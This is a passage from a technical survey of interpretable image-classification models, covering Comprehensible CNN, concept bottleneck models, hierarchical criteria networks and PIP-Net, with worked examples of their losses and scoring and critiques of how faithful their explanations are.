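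On CUB-Families, Comprehensible CNN had the largest share of filters with singleness above 0.9, while the other models peaked at around 0.7. It also had more filters with high homogeneity. One of its filters scored 0.98 for homogeneity and 0.90 for singleness. A ProtoPNet filter with a similar homogeneity of 0.88 had a singleness of only 0.59 because its area covered several parts. Unlike Interpretable CNN, Comprehensible CNN can also mark an attribute that appears in separate places, such as the legs of an animal.

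However, these scores ignore colour, as do the measures for Interpretable CNN, and the regions are large. A filter named "green head" would get a perfect score for responding to beaks, which belong to the head region. In *Towards Fully Interpretable Deep Neural Networks*, a review of such models, Wickramanayake, Hsu and Lee (2021) attribute the variety of scores in the field to the lack of a clear definition of an interpretable feature. They also call for systematic tests of whether built-in explanations are faithful to the model's decisions, and name only one earlier paper that included such tests.

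### New animals and human judges

If a filter really detects horns, it should also find them on an animal not in the training data. To test this, Wickramanayake and colleagues froze all the filters of a network trained on Pascal VOC Part and retrained only its linear layer to recognise deer, foxes, otters, polar bears and rabbits. The network reached 96% accuracy. They did the same with a network trained on CUB, retraining it to tell eagles from bluebirds in another dataset. It made no errors, though these birds are easy to tell apart.

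The attributes behind these decisions were less reliable. Wickramanayake and colleagues list examples of attributes that contributed more than 0.05 to the decisions for each class. The list for deer correctly includes "horn" and "long neck", but also "feathery tail" and "claw". The list for foxes includes "wing", and the one for polar bears includes "beak". Of the 43 entries for the seven classes, 17 are wrong. Wickramanayake and colleagues blame visual similarity for many of the errors and show a polar bear whose muzzle looks like a beak from the camera's angle. The Wikipedia descriptions may have contributed too. If every bird in the training data has the phrases "beak", "wing" and "feathery tail", no counter-image can show one of these attributes without the others. Accuracy was still high, so a linear layer can find useful weights for filters even when their names are wrong for the new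 animals.

In a user study, 20 volunteers compared Comprehensible CNN with three other models on 40 photographs from CUB-Families. For each photograph, they saw the region that most activated a filter in each model, in random order and without the models' names. They ranked the four regions from 1 (easiest to understand and best at locating a body part) to 4. Comprehensible CNN had the best mean rank, 1.88, ahead of ProtoPNet (2.21), Interpretable CNN (2.74) and CAM (3.18).

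The study tested how well the models located parts. It showed volunteers a diagram of the bird's parts but did not ask them whether a phrase fitted the region, so a filter named "red leg" that neatly outlined a beak could have ranked first.

### Percentages that exaggerate

To explain a decision, Comprehensible CNN lists the phrases with the largest contributions and gives each a percentage. For one photograph of a common tern, "orange beak" gets 87% and "black head" 6%. A reader would probably conclude that the beak supplied almost all the evidence. But these percentages are not shares of the class score. Wickramanayake and colleagues apply a softmax to the contributions c_k:

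percentage of k = e^(c_k) / Σ_j e^(c_j)

Suppose only two attributes contribute, one with 5 and the other with 3. Their shares of the total are 62.5% and 37.5%, but the softmax gives 88% and 12%. The softmax depends only on the difference between contributions, so 105 and 103 would give the same percentages, although the two are nearly equal. Doubling both contributions to 10 and 6 would leave the shares unchanged but change the softmax output to 98% and 2%.

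The softmax also gives a percentage to attributes that contribute nothing, because e^0 = 1. If the other 396 filters for CUB had contributions of zero, they would together receive 70% in this example, leaving 26% and 4% for the two attributes that do contribute. Under the same assumption, the tern's contributions would be about 8.5 for the beak and 5.8 for the head, which are shares of 59% and 41%. The real contributions of the other filters are unknown, but the calculation shows how far the printed percentages can be from the shares.

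The softmax also obscures negative contributions. The paper states no constraint on the sign of the class weights, so an attribute may count against a class. The softmax turns every contribution into a positive number, so a contribution of −4 appears as a percentage close to zero, much like that of an attribute that played no part. Printing the signed contributions directly would avoid these distortions.

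### The cost of the labels

Ten sentences per photograph are expensive to collect, and few datasets have them, so Wickramanayake and colleagues also trained a version with fewer descriptions. They sorted the photographs of each species into five clusters and applied the description of one central photograph to its whole cluster. This reduced the number of training photographs that needed descriptions from 5,994 to about 1,000, and accuracy on CUB fell only from 80.1% to 78.9%. They did not report whether the filters still matched their phrases. That check matters more for this version because a description of one bird can be wrong for others in its cluster.

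Concept bottleneck models use attribute labels directly. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) trained a network to predict a list of human-chosen attributes, and a second, smaller model to predict the class from that list alone. For CUB, the list has 112 yes-or-no attributes and the second model is a single linear layer. The labels come from CUB's crowd workers, who gave about 330,000 answers. Because the answers are noisy, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If most crows in the data have black wings, every crow gets the label "black wings".

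Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training a bottleneck model. In an independent bottleneck, the two parts are trained separately, the second on the true attributes. In a sequential bottleneck, the second part is trained on the attributes that the first part predicts. In a joint bottleneck, both parts are trained together, so the attribute layer can also adapt to the classification task. On CUB, the independent, sequential and joint models had accuracies of 76.0%, 75.7% and 80.1%, compared with 82.5% for a standard network. But a person can correct a wrong attribute in a bottleneck model and see the prediction change, and correcting several groups of attributes substantially improved accuracy on CUB. The bottleneck models also depended less on backgrounds. When Koh and colleagues gave each species its own type of background in training and shuffled the backgrounds for the test, the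 error rate was 48% for the joint model and 63% for the standard one.

The attribute layer in these models is a list of numbers, with no feature map to show where the network detected a black wing. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that the evidence often comes from somewhere other than the named part. The majority-vote labels agree with the labels for single photographs in only about 82% of cases, because a leg may be hidden or a female may be coloured differently from the male. Yet Koh and colleagues' models matched the majority-vote labels about 97% of the time. To do this, a model has to predict attributes that are not visible, which it can do by recognising the species first. Saralajew and colleagues also trained classifiers on each photograph's own attribute labels, and these identified only about 37% of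 birds correctly. This figure is rough because the labels contain errors, but it is far below the 70% or more that bottleneck models reach.

Saralajew and colleagues built a model in which each attribute score depends on a single 33-by-33-pixel patch, to see which part of the image the evidence for each attribute comes from. With majority-vote labels, the strongest patch was close to the right part for 80% of head attributes but only 18% of body attributes, because the model often used the head to predict the colour of the body. With labels for single photographs, it was close for 59% of head attributes and 46% of body attributes, but only 8% for tails and 4% for legs.

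Saralajew and colleagues did not examine Comprehensible CNN, but their results are relevant to it. Its descriptions of single photographs avoid the majority vote, which should help. But its filters can draw on a large part of the image and are trained with the classification loss as well as the phrase losses. In the audit, both conditions let species information into the attribute scores. Adding the classification loss to the patch model made its scores more useful for identifying species but reduced their accuracy as attribute labels from 90% to 71%. Comprehensible CNN's association accuracy of 84.1% is an average over all phrases, so it could hide poor results for small parts such as legs.

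*TCNL* (Wang and Zhu, 2022) needs even more detailed labels. Wang and Zhu asked 79 people which features matter for recognising mammals and settled on head, torso, leg and overall shape. Annotators then outlined the heads, torsos and legs pixel by pixel in 2,500 photographs of five kinds of mammal, while an edge filter produced the overall shapes. The network has a separate branch of layers for each of the four concepts. During training, a further network has to redraw each concept from the output of its branch, which forces the branch to keep information about that concept. Accuracy on the mammals rose from 68% to 82% with VGG-11 and from 70% to 74% with ResNet-50, but on a second dataset, of indoor scenes, it fell for both. The model learns only four broad concepts, none as specific as "red leg", and each corresponds to a whole branch instead of one filter. Wang and Zhu acknowledge that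 the method relies on annotated data.

Since then, models trained on images and text from the web have taken over much of the labelling. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes three common ways to label attributes automatically: comparing the image with the attribute's name in a shared embedding space, running an object detector, or asking a vision-language model whether the attribute is present. Adjective-noun phrases are also still in use. *Fine-grained CLIP fine-tuning with self-annotated region alignment* (2026) extracts them from image captions and uses a heat map to match each one to a region of the image, so nobody has to mark the regions by hand. A version of Comprehensible CNN built today could get its labels z_k in these ways with little manual work, but it would inherit the labelling model's mistakes.

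Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, do without attribute labels for single images altogether. They start from CLIP, a network that turns images and texts into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that a picture and its caption get similar ones. Their method needs class labels and a hierarchy of categories, such as animal, mammal and cat. The embedding of a class is the average over its training photographs, and that of a broader category is the average over the categories below it. Each concept is the difference between a category and the one above it, so the embedding of "cat" is a sum of steps:

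cat = animal + (mammal − animal) + (cat − mammal)

To classify a new photograph, the method works down the hierarchy. At each level it finds the step that best accounts for what remains of the photograph's embedding, keeping several candidate paths in case an early choice was wrong. A linear layer then predicts the class from the sizes of the steps. With few training photographs per class, the method was more accurate on ImageNet than the other interpretable models in the comparison, including a concept bottleneck, and recovered the right concepts more often.

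In this comparison, however, the right concepts are the categories above the true class in the hierarchy, so the score does not measure whether the method responded to anything a person would see in the photograph. The steps also have no visual names. Nguyen and colleagues used the language model GPT-5 to describe some of them, and for the step from bear to polar bear it produced "thick matte white fur blending with snow". This description is plausible, but it was added afterwards, and the method has no feature map that could show where the white fur is in the photograph. The results also depend on the quality of the hierarchy. ImageNet comes with a carefully edited one, but for CIFAR-100, a dataset of 100 everyday classes, Nguyen and colleagues had a language model generate one.

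## Hierarchical Criteria Network: a class as a broader category plus attributes

Nguyen and colleagues describe a cat as an animal plus a series of steps towards "cat". Liu, Wang, Shan and Chen had already built a network around this kind of definition in *What is a Tabby?* (2021). People often define a tabby as a domestic cat with stripes, dots or lines. The definition names a broader (superordinate) category and adds the attributes that set tabbies apart from other domestic cats. Liu and colleagues call such a definition a criterion, and their Hierarchical Criteria Network (HCN) learns criteria while learning to classify images.

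HCN has two streams. One is a convolutional network that maps a photograph to a point in a high-dimensional space. The other places the categories of a taxonomy (a tree that runs from broad categories to specific ones) in the same space. Each category is a linear combination of the broader category above it and a set of attributes, which the network learns. Training reduces both streams' errors in predicting labels across the hierarchy. Liu and colleagues tested HCN on CIFAR-100 and the standard 1,000-class version of ImageNet.

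### A spotted dog

The idea is older than HCN. Hwang and Sigal (2014), in *A Unified Semantic Embedding*, argued that "spotted dog" describes a dalmatian better than a full list of its features does. The phrase is shorter because "dog" already covers features such as the legs and tail, and they consider it more exact because "dog" also includes properties that are hard to put into words, such as the shape of the head.

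The drawback of this second advantage is that only "spotted" in "spotted dog" is an attribute that a person can look for in the picture, whereas in a flat model such as Comprehensible CNN, every part of the explanation is. The word "dog" is familiar, but it doesn't show which pixels led the network to classify the animal as a dog.

In a hierarchy, a class's definition only has to separate it from its siblings, the other classes with the same parent. Classes with different parents can therefore share attributes. Hwang and Sigal describe a tiger as a striped feline, and a tabby is a striped domestic cat, so one attribute for stripes can serve both. A flat model would need more attributes to tell the two apart.

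### From image to criterion to decision

Hwang and Sigal's formulas show how such a definition can lead to a decision. Their method multiplies a list of image features x by a learned matrix W, which gives the image a position z = Wx. Every category c has a position u_c in the same space, and so does every attribute. The method assigns the image to the nearest category. A term in the training loss pulls each category towards its definition:

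R = Σ_c ‖u_c − u_p − U^A β_c‖² + γ₂ ‖β_c + β_o‖²

Here u_p is the position of the parent, the columns of U^A are the positions of the attributes, and β_c contains the weights of the attributes in the definition of c. The weights must lie between 0 and a limit γ₁, which is meant to keep the combination sparse. Hwang and Sigal rule out negative weights because it makes more sense to describe an object by attributes it has than by attributes it lacks.

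The second part of R discourages a category from using the same attributes as its parent or siblings, whose weights are β_o. If two siblings each give stripes a weight of 0.5, the squared sum is (0.5 + 0.5)² = 1. If one gives 0.5 to stripes and the other gives 0.5 to spots, it is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5.

Suppose the parent is "domestic cat" and the definitions fit exactly:

tabby = domestic cat + 0.8 · stripes

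Persian = domestic cat + 0.8 · long fur

Suppose also that the two attributes are perpendicular vectors of length 1. A photograph of a tabby lies 0.7 away from "domestic cat" in the direction of stripes and 0.2 in the direction of long fur. Its squared distance to "tabby" in these two directions is (0.7 − 0.8)² + 0.2² = 0.05, and to "Persian" it is 0.7² + (0.2 − 0.8)² = 0.85. The photograph may also differ from "domestic cat" in other directions, but that adds the same amount to both squared distances, so the photograph is still closer to "tabby" and is classified as one.

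The responses in this calculation are relative to the parent. The 0.7 measures how much more striped the animal is than "domestic cat", so the same coat could give a much lower response under a parent whose members are all striped.

The classification loss compares the correct class y with every other class k:

L_C = Σ_k max(0, 1 + ‖z − u_y‖² − ‖z − u_k‖²)

In the example, "Persian" adds 1 + 0.05 − 0.85 = 0.2 to the loss. Training would therefore still move the photograph closer to "tabby" and further from "Persian", although the classification is already correct. A similar loss compares the image's broader categories with their siblings, and another pulls the image towards its class's labelled attributes.

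The definition of a tabby contains an "or", which a sum does not fully capture. Suppose the directions for stripes, dots and lines are at right angles to each other and each have a weight of 1. A cat with a response of 1 for stripes and 0 for the other two is at a squared distance of 2 from "tabby", but only 1 from an unmarked sibling class at the same position as "domestic cat". The method would therefore choose the sibling. The network could avoid this by learning one broader attribute for any marked coat, but the explanation would be less specific.

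Nguyen and colleagues provide some evidence that categories combine in this way. Ideally, the step from parent to child is at right angles to the parent, so that adding white fur to a bear does not make it less of a bear. In CLIP's embeddings of ImageNet photographs, the cosine similarity between steps and parents was close to zero, while random pairings had clearly higher values. Part of this result follows from their method, though, because they compute each parent as the average of its children. The steps to the children therefore cancel out and cannot, on average, point towards or away from the parent.

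### Learned definitions

Hwang and Sigal tested their method on Animals with Attributes, a set of 30,475 photographs of 50 kinds of animal. It comes with 85 attributes, labelled for each kind of animal instead of each photograph. They took the broader categories from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning. The table compares some learned definitions with the attributes that people ranked as most relevant:

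| Animal | Attributes ranked highest by people | Learned definition |
|---|---|---|
| Otter | swims, fish, water, new world, small, flippers | musteline mammal: four-legged, flippers, furry, ocean |
| Skunk | smelly, black, stripes, white, tail, furry | musteline mammal: stripes |
| Moose | horns, brown, big, four-legged, new world | deer: arctic, stripes, black |

The hierarchy defines a skunk as a musteline mammal (the weasel family and its relatives) with stripes, which are more useful here than a tail because otters have tails too. The method also defined broader categories for which it had no attribute labels. It defined a primate, for example, as a bipedal animal with hands. However, it wrongly gave the moose stripes.

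Such errors may occur because R only pulls a category towards its definition. Part of the category's position can remain unexplained by any attribute, and the classifier uses the whole position. It could therefore recognise moose reliably even if the printed definition is wrong, so the definition only approximately describes how the classifier decides.

The definitions did not noticeably reduce accuracy. The full method classified 46.4% of photographs correctly, compared with 44.8% for the same kind of classifier without attributes or broader categories. The standard errors were 1.3 and 1.8 points, so the gain may be due to chance. The definitions seem more useful when training photographs are scarce. In a test with ten new kinds of animal and two training photographs of each, the method raised accuracy from 38.9% to 49.9%.

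These experiments used fixed features from an existing network, so W could only recombine those features. HCN instead includes a convolutional network in the model. It also learns its own attributes without attribute labels, but these attributes need names before anyone can read a criterion such as "domestic cat with stripes".

Even in a recent method, such names can make the evidence look tidier than it is. For example, GPT-5 described the step from bear to polar bear by summarizing the ten phrases that Nguyen and colleagues found closest to that step. The phrases, which included "white cue ball" and "white coat with lemon markings", suggest that the step mostly encodes whiteness, but the summary mentions only thick white fur and snow.

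### What a broader category has in common

A definition such as "domestic cat with stripes" assumes that the network has learned what domestic cats share, but it may instead have learned a separate feature for each breed. In an example from the cat family in *What Do You See in Common?* (Manogaran, Maruf and colleagues, 2024), one detector for a lion's mane and another for a bobcat's spotted back can together recognise every photograph of the two species, though neither feature is common to both. The paper calls such detectors over-specific.

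Their model, HComP-Net, learns prototypes for every branching point in the tree of life, with the aim of finding traits that related species share. For each prototype, it adds a loss with one term per species below that branch:

−Σ_d log tanh(G_d)

G_d is the prototype's total response to the photographs of species d in a training batch. Tanh rises steeply from 0 and levels off near 1, so strong responses to one species cannot make up for weak responses to another. For example, a mane detector with totals of 3 for lions and 0.05 for bobcats has a loss of 3.0, while a prototype with a total of 1 for each species has a loss of 0.54, even though its combined total is lower. A second loss penalises responses to species on neighbouring branches.

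Some groups may have no visible trait in common, especially near the top of the tree. HComP-Net therefore also learns a mask that marks over-specific prototypes. To find them, it multiplies a prototype's highest response to each species, so a single low value makes the product small. With highest responses of 0.95 for lions and 0.05 for bobcats, the product is about 0.05, compared with 0.64 if both are 0.8. The mask does not affect the classification, which protects accuracy but means the model can still recognise the cat family by manes and spots. The class weights are non-negative, as in PIP-Net, the prototype model that HComP-Net builds on.

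### Errors that pass down

If a classifier chooses the broader category first, a mistake there makes the correct class unreachable. ImageNet's version of the WordNet hierarchy has 14 levels. A classifier that was right 99% of the time at each level, with independent errors, would follow the whole path correctly only 87% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping up to 32 candidate paths on ImageNet. As they increased the number from 1 to 32, the recovered categories became more accurate and running time rose only modestly.

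Hwang and Sigal compare a photograph with all classes at once, which avoids an irreversible first choice. The position of the parent category still matters. In a close-up of striped fur, stripes cannot separate a tabby from a tiger, so the network has to rely on any remaining evidence of "domestic cat" in the picture.

Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model*, present HIL-CBM, which has one layer of general concepts for predicting a broader category, such as "dog", and another layer of specific concepts for predicting a class, such as "Tibetan mastiff". CLIP provides the training signal for the concepts. One loss encourages both layers to use the same region of the image, and another encourages the two predictions to agree. Unlike HCN, HIL-CBM predicts the class alongside the broader category instead of building the class out of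 it.

The broad and specific predictions agreed for 89.6% of photographs in CUB and 84.4% in ImageNet. For about one in six ImageNet photographs, the explanation could therefore contradict itself, with a broad prediction of "cat" and a specific prediction of "golden retriever". The specific classifier's predictions fell in the correct broader category for 87.8% of ImageNet photographs, while the classifier trained to predict the broader category was correct for only 81.5% with a ResNet-50 backbone and 84.6% with a stronger one. Forcing the specific prediction to follow the broad one would therefore have introduced errors on ImageNet.

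With ResNet-50, HIL-CBM reached 75.5% accuracy for specific classes on ImageNet, close to the standard model's 76.1%. Xie and colleagues also asked 50 people to rate explanations for 35 ImageNet photographs on a scale from 1 to 5. HIL-CBM scored 3.39 for helping them understand the classification and 3.38 for accuracy, while a concept bottleneck with a single level scored 2.85 and 2.84. The ratings support the idea that people like explanations that go from general to specific. They are weaker evidence that the explanations are correct, because raters could not see whether a concept had responded to the right thing.

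Explicit criteria also let people correct a model, as Liu and colleagues point out for HCN. In an example from Xie and colleagues, the concept "a bell" led HIL-CBM to mistake a bell tower for a church. They corrected the prediction by lowering the concept's weight for "church" and raising it for "bell tower". When the broader category was also wrong, they corrected it first and then allowed only the classes within it. These are single examples, and changing a weight also affects the model's scores for every other photograph with a bell.

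### Where the hierarchy comes from

CIFAR-100 comes with 20 broader categories, and ImageNet's classes are already part of the WordNet hierarchy. Other datasets need a hierarchy from elsewhere. Xie and colleagues used GPT-4 to sort the 200 species in CUB into 70 groups and the 1,000 ImageNet classes into 61. The attributes therefore have to distinguish a CUB species from only about two others in its group on average, compared with about 15 for an ImageNet class.

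A hierarchy based on meaning or ancestry may not group classes by appearance. Xie and colleagues stopped at two levels because the features of "animal", such as breathing and being alive, are hard to see in a photograph. They also left out intermediate categories such as "canine", which may be unfamiliar to users or too similar to the categories above and below them. A category can also have several parents in WordNet, so one class may have several valid definitions.

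The hierarchy is most useful when the exact class is missing from the training data. *Interpretable Image Recognition with Hierarchical Prototypes* (2019) describes a model that predicts a category at each level of a known taxonomy and detects when an image belongs to a new class within a broader one. Such a model could recognise an unfamiliar breed as a domestic cat without choosing between tabby and Persian. Hierarchies can also organise explanations. In *CHiQPM*, Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues use one in a model designed to explain both single decisions and the classifier as a whole.

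## PIP-Net: filters that compete for patches and add evidence

HComP-Net takes its non-negative class weights from PIP-Net, which has no hierarchy. *PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) trains the network with class labels as the only annotation, without the phrases used by Comprehensible CNN or the attribute labels used by a concept bottleneck. The extra training signal comes from the photographs themselves. If a photograph's colours change slightly, a person still sees the same beak in the same place, so the same filter should respond there.

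### The departure from ProtoPNet

PIP-Net is a part-prototype model, a type that became popular with ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced in *This Looks Like That*. ProtoPNet has ten prototypes for every class, or 2,000 for CUB. Each prototype is a list of numbers as long as the backbone's output at a single position. For a new photograph, the network computes the squared distance d² between the prototype and the output at each of 49 positions, and turns it into a similarity:

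log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The constant ε is small, so the similarity is high when the distance is close to zero. The prototype's response is the largest similarity over all positions. For example, in a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, one of the species' prototypes had a response of 6.5 at the head and another had a response of 4.4 at the wing. A linear layer then adds up the weighted responses.

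During training, a loss term called the cluster cost pulls at least one position of every photograph towards a prototype of the right class, and the separation cost pushes all positions away from the prototypes of other classes. Class weights start at 1 for a prototype's own class and −0.5 for every other class. Chen and colleagues then replace each prototype with the nearest output from a training photograph of its class, so that they can show it as a piece of that photograph. Finally, they retrain the class weights with a penalty that moves the negative ones towards zero, to reduce explanations of the form "this bird is one species because it is not another". On cropped CUB photographs, ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than an ordinary network with the same backbone.

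Like training for class-specific filters, the separation cost discourages attributes that classes share, such as red legs. The cluster cost causes a different problem. Nauta and colleagues illustrate it with clip-art pictures of two children, who are happy if the picture contains a sun or a dog and sad otherwise. The cost rewards a prototype that fits all the happy pictures, so training can produce a polysemantic filter, a single prototype that responds to both suns and dogs.

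PIP-Net treats each output channel of its backbone as a prototype and drops the distance calculation. It also drops the allocation of prototypes to classes, so any class can use any prototype.

### From feature maps to class scores

The backbone is either ConvNeXt-tiny, a convolutional network from 2022 with 768 output channels, or ResNet-50, which has 2,048. Nauta and colleagues made the filters in the last layers move in smaller steps, which enlarges the feature maps from 7 by 7 positions to 26 by 26 for ConvNeXt and 28 by 28 for ResNet. They display each position as a patch of 32 by 32 pixels.

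PIP-Net applies a softmax across the channels at every position, so the prototypes' responses there add up to 1. If two prototypes have raw responses of 3 and 1 and the others are negligible, the softmax gives them 0.88 and 0.12. If the second raw response also rose to 3, the first prototype would drop to 0.5, although its own filter responds as strongly as before. Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond L₂*, treat this as a fixed budget, in which whatever one prototype receives at a position is unavailable to the others.

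The budget affects which attributes the network can learn. A patch with an orange beak cannot fully activate both a prototype for "orange" and one for "beak", so a single prototype for orange beaks fits the design better. Patches of sky and leaves must also activate some prototype, but those prototypes can have zero weight for every class.

Max pooling then reduces each feature map to one number, p_d, which Nauta and colleagues call the presence score of prototype d. Many prototypes can have presence scores near 1 in the same photograph, as long as they respond in different places. The presence scores form the attribute layer, and a linear layer with non-negative class weights turns them into the class scores s_k.

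### Learning prototypes from altered photographs

Training begins with ten passes through the photographs without any class labels. Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023) describe the procedure in *Supplementary material for PIP-Net*. A program first shifts, rotates or shears each photograph at random. It then makes two versions, called views, with separate random changes to properties such as brightness, contrast and hue, and crops each view slightly. The same position still shows roughly the same pixels in both views. The alignment loss rewards the network for assigning that position to the same prototype in both:

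L_A = −(1/HW) Σ_(h,w) log(z′_hw · z″_hw)

H and W are the height and width of the feature maps, and z′_hw and z″_hw are the lists of softmax outputs at position (h, w) in the two views. The dot multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds the products. If both views assign the position entirely to the same prototype, the sum is 1 and the loss is 0. If one view gives two prototypes 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the sum is 0.18 and the loss is 1.7.

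The two views can agree and still have a nonzero loss. If both split the position evenly between two prototypes, their dot product is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The loss therefore also pushes presence scores towards 0 or 1, which are easier to interpret than a score of 0.5.

The network could reduce the alignment loss to zero by assigning every position in every photograph to the same prototype. The tanh loss prevents this:

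L_T = −(1/D) Σ_d log(tanh(Σ_b p_bd) + ε)

D is the number of prototypes, and p_bd is the presence score of prototype d in photograph b of a training batch. As in HComP-Net, tanh levels off near 1, so the loss depends on whether a prototype occurs in the batch but hardly on how often. A prototype whose presence scores total 2 adds only 0.04 to the sum over prototypes, and one with a total of 40 adds almost nothing. The loss therefore penalizes a prototype for a wing marking that appears in two photographs only slightly more than one for the sky, which appears in dozens.

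The second phase lasts 60 passes and adds the class labels. Its total loss is

L = 2 · L_C + 5 · L_A + 2 · L_T

where L_C is the usual classification loss. It mainly sets the class weights, but it also adjusts the prototypes to the classes.

### The training score

The classification loss needs probabilities, which usually come from a softmax over the class scores. When scores are large, the softmax exaggerates the lead of the highest one, as it does in Comprehensible CNN's percentages. In an example from Nauta and colleagues, scores of 1.2, 6.5 and 2.1 become probabilities of 0.5%, 98.3% and 1.2%. If the second class is correct, the loss is then already close to zero, so training does little to remove the weights that add to the other two classes' scores. These leftover weights make PIP-Net's explanations longer than necessary.

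During training, Nauta and colleagues therefore replace each class score with log((pω)² + 1), where pω is their notation for the sum s_k:

o_k = log(s_k² + 1)

The softmax undoes the logarithm, so the probability of class k is (s_k² + 1) divided by the sum of this quantity over all classes. In the example, the probabilities become 4.8%, 84.6% and 10.6%. If training removes the weights that give the third class its 2.1 points, the second class rises to 92.6%. With an ordinary softmax over the scores, this change would raise it only from 98.3% to 99.4%. The training score therefore continues to favor removing irrelevant weights, and PIP-Net sets any weight below 0.001 to zero.

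The transformation also keeps a score of zero at zero, since log 1 = 0. Standard normalisation layers would give absent prototypes nonzero values, so the output could no longer show that the network had found no evidence for any class. The training algorithm learns the exponent. *PiPViT* (2025), which describes a related model for retinal images, recommends exponents above 2 so that strongly present prototypes count more and weak ones less.

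At test time, PIP-Net uses the plain scores s_k and ignores presence scores below 0.1. Dropping the transformation does not change which class scores highest, because o_k increases with s_k as long as s_k is not negative.

### One decision

Nauta and colleagues give [0.9, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.8, 1.0] as an example of the presence scores of six prototypes. Suppose class A has weights of 3 and 2 for prototypes 1 and 5, class B has weights of 5 and 1 for prototypes 4 and 6, and all other weights are zero:

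| Prototype | Presence | Weight for A | Contribution to A | Weight for B | Contribution to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 3 | 2.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 2 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Class score | | | 4.3 | | 1.5 |

PIP-Net predicts class A. Its explanation shows prototypes 1 and 5, the patches where they respond, and their contributions, which add up to exactly 4.3.

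These two prototypes account for A's score but don't guarantee that A beats B. Soria and colleagues calculate how many presence scores a person would have to know to be certain which class wins. If the person knows only the scores for prototypes 1 and 5, B could still have up to 6 points, because prototypes 4 and 6 might both be fully present. Learning that prototype 4 is nearly absent, with a presence score of only 0.1, lowers B's maximum to 1.5, so the person needs three scores to be certain that A wins.

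Soria and colleagues trained their own PIP-Nets and found that the smallest explanations of this kind needed 18 prototypes on average for CUB and 103 for a dataset of 102 kinds of flower. Showing only the few prototypes that support the chosen class therefore leaves out much of what decides the outcome. ProtoPNet needed 314 prototypes for CUB, and Soria and colleagues conclude that sparse layers with non-negative weights suit such guarantees better.

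### What non-negative weights change

Requiring non-negative weights does not, by itself, restrict which decisions a linear layer can make. The argument below, which is not from Nauta and colleagues, uses only the formula for s_k.

Take any layer with positive and negative weights, and add a constant c_d to the weight of attribute d for every class. The score of class k becomes

Σ_d p_d · (w_dk + c_d) = s_k + Σ_d p_d · c_d

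The last sum is the same for every class, so it changes neither the differences between class scores nor their ranking. If c_d is large enough to raise each attribute's lowest weight to zero, all the weights are non-negative. Every signed layer therefore has a non-negative equivalent that predicts the same classes.

For example, let "cat" have a weight of 2 for a tail and −1 for stripes, and let "tabby" have a weight of 1 for each. Adding 1 to both stripe weights gives 2 and 0 for "cat" and 1 and 2 for "tabby". A photograph with a response of 1 for the tail and 0.8 for stripes scores 1.2 for "cat" and 1.8 for "tabby" before the change, and 2.0 and 2.6 after it. "Tabby" leads by 0.6 both times, but the explanation changes because stripes no longer count against "cat" and count twice as much for "tabby".

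Subtracting 1 from both tail weights would also leave the ranking unchanged, but the tail would then contribute nothing to "tabby". The same decisions can therefore come with different contributions, although the difference between an attribute's contributions to any two classes stays fixed.

In the same example, a cat without stripes should count as "cat", but the absent stripes contribute zero whatever their weight. "Cat" wins only because the tail gives it one point more than "tabby", even though tabbies have tails too. *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations* (2024) describes the general imbalance. If two classes share N features, the first has one more, and every feature counts equally, the first can score N + 1 points and the second only N. Counting the absence of the extra feature as evidence would let both score N + 1. Negative weights on presence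 scores do not achieve this, because an absent feature's score is zero. They would not break the tie between zebra and tiger when grass hides the hooves, either. A separate constant for each class would break it, but then a picture without any evidence would no longer score zero for every class.

The non-negativity constraint matters when combined with sparsity. Suppose an attribute counts against one of 200 species, with a weight of −1, and has a weight of zero for the rest. The non-negative equivalent has a weight of zero for that species and 1 for the other 199. The training score discourages this increase from one nonzero weight to 199, so the network has to find other attributes that count in favour of the right species.

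It also matters when the model uses the values of the scores and not only their ranking. PIP-Net can abstain when all class scores are near zero. After the conversion, a picture that shows only this one attribute would score 1 for 199 species, so the ranking would stay the same but PIP-Net would no longer abstain. The training score also depends on the values. It squares s_k, so a score of −3 would have the same effect as a score of 3.

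*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) retrained PIP-Net, ProtoPNet and ProtoPool, a successor of ProtoPNet whose classes share prototypes. PIP-Net was the most accurate on all four datasets, although it was the only one without negative weights. On CUB, ProtoPNet had about one negative weight for every four positive ones, and ProtoPool about one for every two. This fits the argument above but does not establish it, because the models also differ in other ways. Newer models still use non-negative weights. *Part-Set Prototypes for Explainable Mountain Gazelles Sex Classification* (2026) combines them with a layer that has no constants, so each class score is an exact sum of supporting evidence.

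### Accuracy and size

Nauta and colleagues compared PIP-Net with earlier part-prototype models on CUB. The last column counts the prototypes that were present and had a nonzero weight for at least one class, and gives the number for the predicted class in brackets.

| Model | Accuracy | Prototypes in the model | Prototypes per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, ConvNeXt | 84.3% | 495 | 10 (4) |
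| PIP-Net, ResNet-50 | 82.0% | 731 | 12 (5) |
| ProtoPNet | 79.2% | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| ProtoPool | 85.5% | 202 | 202 |

In these 2023 figures, ProtoPool was slightly more accurate than PIP-Net and had fewer prototypes overall, so PIP-Net's main advantage is its shorter explanations. PIP-Net's accuracy also depends partly on pretraining. For CUB, Nauta and colleagues used backbones pretrained on iNaturalist, a large collection of wildlife photographs. Schlinge and colleagues started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and reached only 74.0%. They attribute the gap mainly to their coarser feature maps of 7 by 7 positions, but the different pretraining may have contributed.

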